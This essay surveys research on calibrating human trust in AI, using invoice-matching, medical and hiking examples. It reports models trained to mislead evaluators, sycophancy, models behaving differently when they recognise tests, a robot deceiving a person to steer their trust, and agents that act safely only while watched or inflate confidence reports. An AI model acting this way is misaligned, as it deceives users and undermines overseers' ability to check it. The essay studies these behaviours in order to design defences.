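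Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how RLHF affects people's ability to evaluate a model's outputs. They gave evaluators between three and ten minutes to judge whether each output was correct. RLHF made the model better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong outputs as correct rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and 18.3% on programming problems. The developers of such a model would not have intended this, because they would have been rewarding work that looked correct.

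In this case the report responds to users in general. Training shapes the model before any particular person reads its answer, and the model would give a wary reader the same answer as a trusting one. The distortion stays fixed until the next version comes out, so a reader could learn to correct for it, as Li and Steyvers' participants did. But those participants found out after every trial whether the AI had been right. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had to judge that for themselves, and the model's training made them worse at it.

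Later work suggests that approval training is not the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of small open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Before preference training, developers fine-tune a model on examples of instructions and good responses. The table gives sycophancy scores in per cent after that fine-tuning and then after preference training:

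| Measure | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a right answer when the user objects | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Agrees with an opinion the user has stated | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Flatters or spares the user when giving advice | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it in four others. Across all nine, it rose by only about 0.3 points on average. The largest increase after fine-tuning came from a later stage that rewarded OLMo 3 for answers a program could check, not for approval. In that stage, the model's rate of agreeing with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%.

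These results are compatible with those of Wen and colleagues, who measured whether people accept wrong answers, not whether a model agrees with its user. But they weaken the common explanation that models became sycophantic because users rewarded them for it. If Yang, Zehr and colleagues are right, much of the behaviour comes from the examples developers chose. A model can then respond strongly to its current user even if users in general had little influence on its training. However, the three families learned from fixed sets of preferences, and the results may differ for a company that keeps retraining on its customers' ratings.

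In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was overly flattering, as *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) recounts. On that paper's benchmark, larger models and models trained to reason were less sycophantic than others in the same family.

Training a model to agree could also damage its confidence calibration, but Sahoo's *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (April 2026) did not find a statistically significant effect, despite its title. Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for agreeing with wrong answers and a bonus for sounding certain, then measured calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, on 1,000 exam questions. The error was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 for one trained on correct answers and 0.103 for the sycophantic one (p = 0.38 against the original and 0.41 against the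 model trained on correct answers).

This is weak evidence in either direction. The training was short, and Sahoo reports that the model had resisted wrong suggestions beforehand. The confidence figures also came from the model's internal probabilities on ordinary exam questions. A model could stay calibrated on those questions and still become overconfident whenever a user states a view.

### When a model recognises a test

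Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI refers to findings on this ability and cautions readers to weigh them before treating a lack of observed failures as proof that the model is reliable in other settings. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its test results are not a fair sample of its ordinary behaviour.

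A model that recognises a test would give response-dependent reports only if it also treated checked and unchecked work differently, as Volkswagen's software did.

### Wording, length and trust

People's trust in a model can also change while its accuracy and confidence stay the same. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compares people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's confidence, the gap between people's confidence and the model's narrowed, and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

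A long explanation misleads trusting and wary readers with the same words, like the formal photograph that made a research article more credible. This effect of length is not a response to the individual user or to users in general. It could become a response to users in general if developers trained models on ratings from people who found long answers convincing. The improvement from better wording supports the classic account, since it shows that an honest and stable display can bring trust closer to capability.

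A model's wording can also depend on the user, and it can mislead even when the underlying answer is firm. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that, in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba, models often bury their corrections of users' false claims in indirect or affirmative phrasing. The phrasing was related to how well the replies corrected people's beliefs. In Ook Lee's experiment, OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its full replies to a challenge by conceding to the user, with phrases such as "You're right", although it abandoned only 20% of its correct answers. A user who read only the opening would often wrongly think the model had changed its answer.

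Two studies leave open how people would adjust to such a model over months. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, participants talked with a live model, but the researchers had fixed its manner in advance and each discussion lasted only three or four exchanges. Li and Steyvers' participants had more practice, but the distortion they learned was fixed. An experiment could make the AI's stated confidence change with each participant's willingness to accept it, which would directly test whether people can learn to interpret a report that is adjusting to them.

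## Whether calibrated trust can remain the goal

When a system's reports change with a person's trust, calibration is a poor measure of how well the two work together. The operator in the invoice example was well calibrated but was using labels that had lost most of their value. Some researchers would keep calibration as the goal and define it more carefully. Others would aim for a better relationship between person and machine, limit calibration to well-defined decisions, or change what people and systems gain from honesty and checking.

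The field has no single definition of its goal, appropriate trust, according to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023). The review describes a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

### Measuring reliance against a rational benchmark

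Researchers usually call reliance on an AI appropriate when people accept its correct advice and reject its wrong advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this definition leads to contradictions. People who do better with an AI's help than alone, but worse than the AI alone, seem to rely on it too little. Yet in several experiments with this result, most of the lost performance came from accepting wrong advice, which the definition counts as relying too much.

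Guo and colleagues measure reliance only where the person and the AI disagree:

$$\gamma = \Pr[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}]$$

Here $a$ is the final decision, $y^{AI}$ is the AI's recommendation and $y^{H}$ is the person's earlier judgement. They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and knows how likely the AI and the person each are to be right.

Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no diagnoses, so one of them is right each time. The AI is right in 90% of the 50 cases with clear scans and 30% of the 50 with blurred scans. The doctor follows the AI on 40 of the clear scans and 20 of the blurred ones.

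| Decision-maker | Cases in which they follow the AI | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 100 | 60 |
| Ideal | 50 | 80 |
| Ideal, but made to follow the AI as often as the doctor does | 60 | 76 |
| Doctor | 60 | 64 |

Always following the AI is the baseline, $R_\varnothing$, because it beats always following the doctor, which gives 40 correct diagnoses. If $R$ is the ideal score, $R^m$ the ideal score at the doctor's level of reliance and $B$ the doctor's own score, the doctor's shortfall has two parts:

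$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R-R^m}{R-R_\varnothing} \qquad\qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m-B}{R-R_\varnothing}$$

The doctor's reliance loss, from following the AI too often, is 20%, and the discrimination loss, from following it in the wrong cases, is 60%. Teaching the doctor the AI's average accuracy would address only the smaller loss. Discrimination loss measures what Lee and See call poor resolution.

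Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed an experiment in which an AI helped people answer law-school admission questions. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People relied on it more than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even the ideal decision-maker gained little from adding human judgement. That experiment could hardly have shown people and AI doing better together than either could alone, however well people calibrated their trust.

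The benchmark is harder to interpret when reports depend on how the user behaves. Guo and colleagues estimate it from data on the cases, the advice and the answers, and treat the process that produced those data as given. But an operator who checked the invoice system more often would see different labels. At the fixed point, an ideal decision-maker with the same labels and the same number of checks would find no more errors than the operator does. The benchmark would therefore show no loss, even though the operator would find far more errors with honest labels. Similarly, a user who responds perfectly to inflated reports in the Confidence Game reaches the benchmark but misses almost half of the gain that Arghal and colleagues calculate for honest reports.

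One could instead define the benchmark across the situations that different policies produce:

$$\max_a \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[S(a)] \quad\text{would become}\quad \max_a \mathbb{E}_{\pi_a}[S(a)]$$

Here $S$ is the score, $\pi$ is a fixed distribution of cases and advice, and $\pi_a$ is the distribution that results when the decision-maker follows policy $a$. This corresponds to the performatively optimal model in machine learning. To calculate it, researchers would need to know how the system would behave under policies that nobody in their experiment followed.

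The person's own judgement can change too. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) found that people made less effort when the AI was confident. A benchmark that uses judgements people made without the AI may therefore overstate what they contribute when working with it. Agarwal and colleagues give a method for deciding when an AI should assist people and when it should act alone. The method allows for such changes in effort and belief without a detailed model of how people decide.

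Guo and colleagues can drop only one of the four premises behind learning by observation, the need for a fair sample, because their ideal decision-maker already knows how good the advice is. They must still assume that the capability and the display do not depend on the operator and that the standard of success is fixed.

### Making responsiveness the aim

In 2021, John Lee and Erin Chiou revised the framework from Lee's classic review with See. They argued that research on calibration had neglected how people influence automation, and that designers should support an ongoing process of trusting by making automation responsive. Chiou and Jessica Lee then worked to make this idea measurable.

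Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, define responsivity as the ability to anticipate and provide useful responses in varied situations. They accept that operators need good information, but argue that people doing complex work must often decide without all of it, and that too much information can tire them into letting the machine decide. Lane-keeping software would be responsive if it learned that a driver tends to miss the dashboard symbol at dusk and sounded a tone instead.

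Their five working criteria concern both what a machine can do and how it treats the people it works with:

- **Ability:** it has the resources for the task and tells people promptly when it lacks them.
- **Human-centred:** it anticipates a person's needs and notices when they miss a signal.
- **Collaboration:** it makes clear who does what, taking account of preferences it has learned.
- **Contextualisation:** it monitors its surroundings and its own changing capabilities.
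- **Prioritisation:** it puts shared goals, such as a commander's, ahead of the operator's own.

This approach drops the premises that a system's capability and display are independent of the operator, and aims to design that dependence well. It suits systems that adapt to people. But a system can use what it learns about operators either to help them or to exploit them. Software that has learned which warnings a clerk overlooks could repeat those warnings, or it could hold its doubtful matches until the clerk is least attentive.

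The criteria don't clearly separate these uses. Chen and colleagues' simulated robot dropped bottles on purpose so that a trusting person would take over the wine glass. The robot anticipated the person's behaviour and served the team's goal, but it also misled the person about the bottles. Asking users whether a system is responsive may not help either, since people in one study rated a sycophantic chatbot as more respectful than an objective one.

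A better test is whether the adaptation still works once the operator knows about it. A tone at dusk is just as useful to a driver who knows why it sounds. The robot's dropped bottles would stop lowering trust once the person knew the robot could handle bottles safely, and overstated confidence would stop working on a reader who knew the true figure. The test is imperfect, because an unannounced safety drill can be legitimate although it depends on surprise, and people might still find long explanations convincing after learning that length proves nothing. The test also requires someone other than the system to tell the operator what the system is doing.

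Chiou and Lee acknowledge that no instrument yet measures responsivity. They identified 315 highly relevant articles among 2,981 titles and planned to turn their criteria into a rubric and test it with people. They also suggest that a machine could report its uncertainty about whether it is serving the shared goals. Such a report would be useful from an honest system, but a system that gained from being relied on could distort it too.

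### Limiting calibration to well-defined decisions

Michaela Benk and Kacper Sokol, in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, accept calibration as a goal for well-defined decisions but object to using it for everything else. They imagine a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground, and suffers a head injury.

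The hiker was right to believe the tool, but the decision turned out badly. The hiker could also have dealt with the uncertainty by waiting for the fog to clear, turning back or calling someone more experienced. Calibrating trust would not have helped the hiker compare these options with following the tool.

Benk and Sokol build on a distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, people know the possible situations and outcomes, and either know the probabilities or could in principle learn them. In a large world, they may not know what could happen, what their options are or even what they want. Benk and Sokol argue that researchers have extended trust calibration from small worlds to large ones without checking whether its assumptions still hold.

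A defender of calibration can explain the hiking example using Lee and See's idea of functional specificity. The tool was reliable about length, but the hiker treated its advice as a judgement about which path was better in a storm. Trust in the tool's measurements could still be matched to their reliability. The example shows that calibrated trust in one function is not enough for a good decision, which Lee and See could accept.

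The argument about a stable reference point is harder to answer. An AI may change the beliefs, preferences or goals by which a person judges it, whereas a path stays the same length whatever the hiker thinks. Suppose a saver tells an investment app that they want low risk, but after a year of its suggestions they want high returns. 60% of its suggestions were good by the original goal, and 90% were good by the new one. More observation will not show which figure the saver's trust should match.

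Holding the app to the saver's original goal would be wrong if the saver had simply learned what they wanted. Benk and Sokol point out that preferences often take shape while people are deciding. They also argue that experiments tend to avoid the problem of changing goals by keeping goals artificially stable. This makes it hard to know how often AI changes people's goals in ordinary use, and Benk and Sokol's argument is conceptual, so it doesn't provide an estimate.

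Benk and Sokol consider two replies. The first is that people judge decisions by their results, so it would sound absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success, however carefully the hiker had made it. Benk and Sokol would prefer to judge decisions by how people reached them, and they admit that this tendency makes that hard. The second reply is that calibration only needs a better formal definition, such as the one by Guo and colleagues. Benk and Sokol answer that a rational benchmark works only once someone has settled the options and payoffs, which is the hard part of a large-world decision. A 2025 paper by Hullman, Kale and Hartline found that many experiments do not specify the decision well enough. Benk and Sokol agree, but reject the paper's conclusion that studies without defined payoffs should count mainly as descriptive.

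However, restricting calibration to small worlds would not solve the problem of response-dependence. Invoice matching is a small-world task, since each match is right or wrong and the company can work out what an error costs. The operator's calibration still loses most of its value when the labels change in response to checking. A large-world decision can also include a question with a stable answer, such as which path is shorter. It would be better to use calibration only where neither the quantity in question nor the standard for judging it changes in response to the user. Benk and Sokol mainly give up the premise that the standard is fixed.

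*From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (Jain, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) suggests what people could trust when goals are open to dispute. In its example, a physics teacher has an assistant write exercises and intends to move a student on once the student scores at least 80%. The student scores 85% but cannot explain why forces come in equal and opposite pairs, or apply the idea to swimming. In the proposed design, software outside the language model records the assumption that high scores show understanding. If that assumption is in doubt, the software blocks the decision to move on until the evidence meets the teacher's standard or the teacher overrides the block. The software logs any override.

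Such a record could also help the saver by showing when the goal changed and what evidence the saver had at the time, but it could not show whether the change was an improvement. The assistant also proposes what goes into the record, so it could influence the user by leaving out an assumption. Jain and colleagues make predictions that experiments could test, such as fewer mistakes in accepting or overriding advice.

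### Changing the payoffs and the checks

Game-theoretic models assume that a system will respond to its supervisor, and researchers use them to calculate what would make good behaviour worthwhile for the system. *To Monitor Or Not* (Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati, 2019) models a robot that must bring someone coffee and a parcel. Making two trips is safe. Carrying both on one tray takes the robot less effort, but the coffee may spill on the parcel, and the robot doesn't know whether its supervisor would object.

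If the supervisor would object, no fixed pair of choices is stable. A robot under constant watch makes two trips, so the supervisor is wasting time by watching. Once the supervisor stops watching, the robot uses the tray, which gives the supervisor a reason to watch again. The supervisor can escape this cycle by watching at unpredictable times, often enough that the safe plan is cheaper for the robot on average. In simplified form, the condition is

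$$q > \frac{G}{L}$$

where $q$ is the share of the time the supervisor watches, $G$ is what the robot saves by using the tray unobserved, and $L$ is the extra cost to the robot if the supervisor catches and stops it. With Sengupta and colleagues' numbers, $G$ is 4.26 and $L$ is 13, so watching 33% of the time is enough. If the saving doubled, the supervisor would have to watch about 66% of the time.

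The supervisor could instead inspect the robot's plan before it starts. The supervisor would have to do this 43% of the time, because the robot loses less if it is stopped at that stage. But the supervisor loses only 0.95 units by inspecting the safe plan, compared with 8 by watching the robot carry it out, so the average loss from checking falls from about 2.6 to 0.4.

Sengupta and colleagues asked 32 graduate students to divide an hour between watching the robot and grading exams for pay. The best choice was to watch for about 20 minutes. On the first of five trials, 18 students watched more than they needed to, five came close to the best choice, and nine watched so little that the robot took the risky plan. By the last two trials, most choices were near the best one. The students knew the payoffs and saw their results after each trial, and the robot did not adapt to their previous choices.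 Their problem was therefore easier than the one most operators face.

A supervisor who watches often enough will see only safe deliveries. If the supervisor calibrated trust from that record, they would conclude that the robot was safe and stop watching, and the robot would then use the tray. The supervisor therefore has to keep checking even though the checks never find anything. This approach drops the assumption that the robot's behaviour is independent of the operator, and uses unpredictable checks to get a fair sample of that behaviour.

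Sengupta and colleagues assume that the robot does not lie or switch plans after showing one to the supervisor. They also raise the possibility of a robot that behaves well until people stop watching and then breaks their trust when the stakes are high. Checking at a constant rate removes the reward for building up trust this way, but the rate may be too low when the robot's potential gain, $G$, is large. The supervisor therefore has to watch more closely when $G$ is large, but may not know when it is.

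Users who check a system can also protect others. In Bashir and colleagues' model, with the values they use in several simulations, a safe developer earns 3.5 from each user who adopts its system. An unsafe developer earns 3.9 from a user who never checks but only 0.39 from one who does, because that user leaves after the first of ten rounds. If everyone adopts the system at first, safety is more profitable as long as at least 11% of users check, even though the penalty for unsafe systems is only a fifth of the cost of safety.

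This protection is hard to sustain because each user saves effort by leaving the checking to others. When the effort of checking offsets an eighth of the benefit of a safe system, the simulated populations cycle between safety and danger. When it offsets a quarter, most users eventually abandon the technology. The protection also requires developers to treat all users alike. A system that adapted to individuals could behave safely for the 11% who check and unsafely for everyone else.

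A company could also change what the system earns. A scoring rule can reward forecasters for reporting their true beliefs, but Arghal and colleagues note that such rules can fail when the forecaster has a stake in the decision. Suppose, as in their game, an agent earns a fee of 1 for each task it wins and can report a 90% or a 30% chance of success. It wins the task only if it reports 90%. The company deducts $k$ times the squared gap between the reported chance and the result, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that claims 90% on a task with a 30% chance can expect to earn $1 - 0.57k$, so the bluff is profitable unless $k$ is above about 1.75. If $k$ is above about 11, the agent will turn down even tasks with a 90% chance of success. Honesty is the agent's best strategy only between those values, and only if somebody has the power to impose the deduction, which the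 user in the Confidence Game does not.

*Position: Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making* (Doula et al., 2026) treats the display of uncertainty as part of a repeated game that shapes when people accept an AI's output and when they verify it. In a pilot study with 180 people, the paper's mechanism increased verification and sharply reduced blind acceptance of wrong outputs.

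The pilot suggests that a system's design can get people to check more, which the monitoring models require. But people who verified everything would never blindly accept a wrong answer either, so the benefit depends on how much effort the extra checks take. As Arghal and colleagues note, Doula and colleagues also assume that the AI signals its uncertainty by a fixed rule. The result therefore shows how users respond to such a rule, but not whether a system that gains from their acceptance would change how it reports its uncertainty in response.

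### Evidence a system cannot shape

All of these proposals work better with evidence that the system cannot influence, such as outcomes that someone else records. The invoice company could compare its payments with its suppliers' statements every month, which would reveal errors in matches that nobody had checked. Waiting for complaints would be less reliable, because suppliers have more reason to report an underpayment than an overpayment. In Jain and colleagues' example, the assistant wrote the exercises that produced the 85% score, so a question the teacher wrote independently would be better evidence of what the student understood.

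Outside records are least useful for decisions like the saver's, where results may take years to arrive and their value depends on the saver's goals. Unpredictable checks give faster evidence, but only about reliability at the current rate of checking.

A company can test whether a system responds to its operators by randomly assigning them to treat it differently. In the invoice example, ten clerks could check 60% of confident matches and ten could check 30%. About 95 checks per clerk would usually be enough to detect the difference in accuracy between the groups. If clerks chose how much to check, those with harder invoices might check more, which would bias the comparison.

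A quicker test would be to submit the same invoices through two accounts, one with a record of frequent checking and one without. If the checking rates were again 60% and 30%, and every invoice labelled confident for the wary clerk was also labelled confident for the relaxed one, the labels would differ on 15% of invoices. Twenty duplicated invoices would then have a 96% chance of revealing at least one difference, and the company would not need to know which matches were correct. If the system's labels vary by chance, the company would also have to submit duplicates through a single account to measure the normal variation.

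Comparing operators cannot show whether a system has changed in response to its users as a whole. If a developer trains a new version on the approval of all its customers, the labels may get worse for every clerk at once. To detect this, the company would need to run the old and new versions on stored invoices with known answers. Those invoices would have to look like ordinary work, in case the system behaves differently when tested.

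### Combining the proposals

The invoice company could combine several of these proposals. If clerks keep to a fixed rate of random checks, nothing prompts a system that responds only to that rate to change its labels. The clerks can then learn what "confident" means at that rate, and the company can use Guo and colleagues' benchmark to see whether they use the labels well. Calibration has a stable target again, but only while the rate stays the same. The company would still have to try other rates to find out whether any produce better labels.

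Responsive design is compatible with this if the system adapts how it delivers a message but not what its confidence figures mean. One clerk might get a sound and another a flashing symbol, while "90%" means the same accuracy for both.

The proposals are harder to reconcile on whose goals should define success. Guo and colleagues need a scoring rule before they can measure reliance, while Benk and Sokol expect people to work out some of their goals as they decide. Chiou and Lee would have the machine put shared goals ahead of the operator's own. Suppose a hospital wants shorter stays and a doctor wants fewer patients to return after discharge. Advice to send a patient home early could serve the hospital's goal and harm the doctor's. The two would have to agree on how to weigh these goals before anyone could say how far the doctor should trust the advice.
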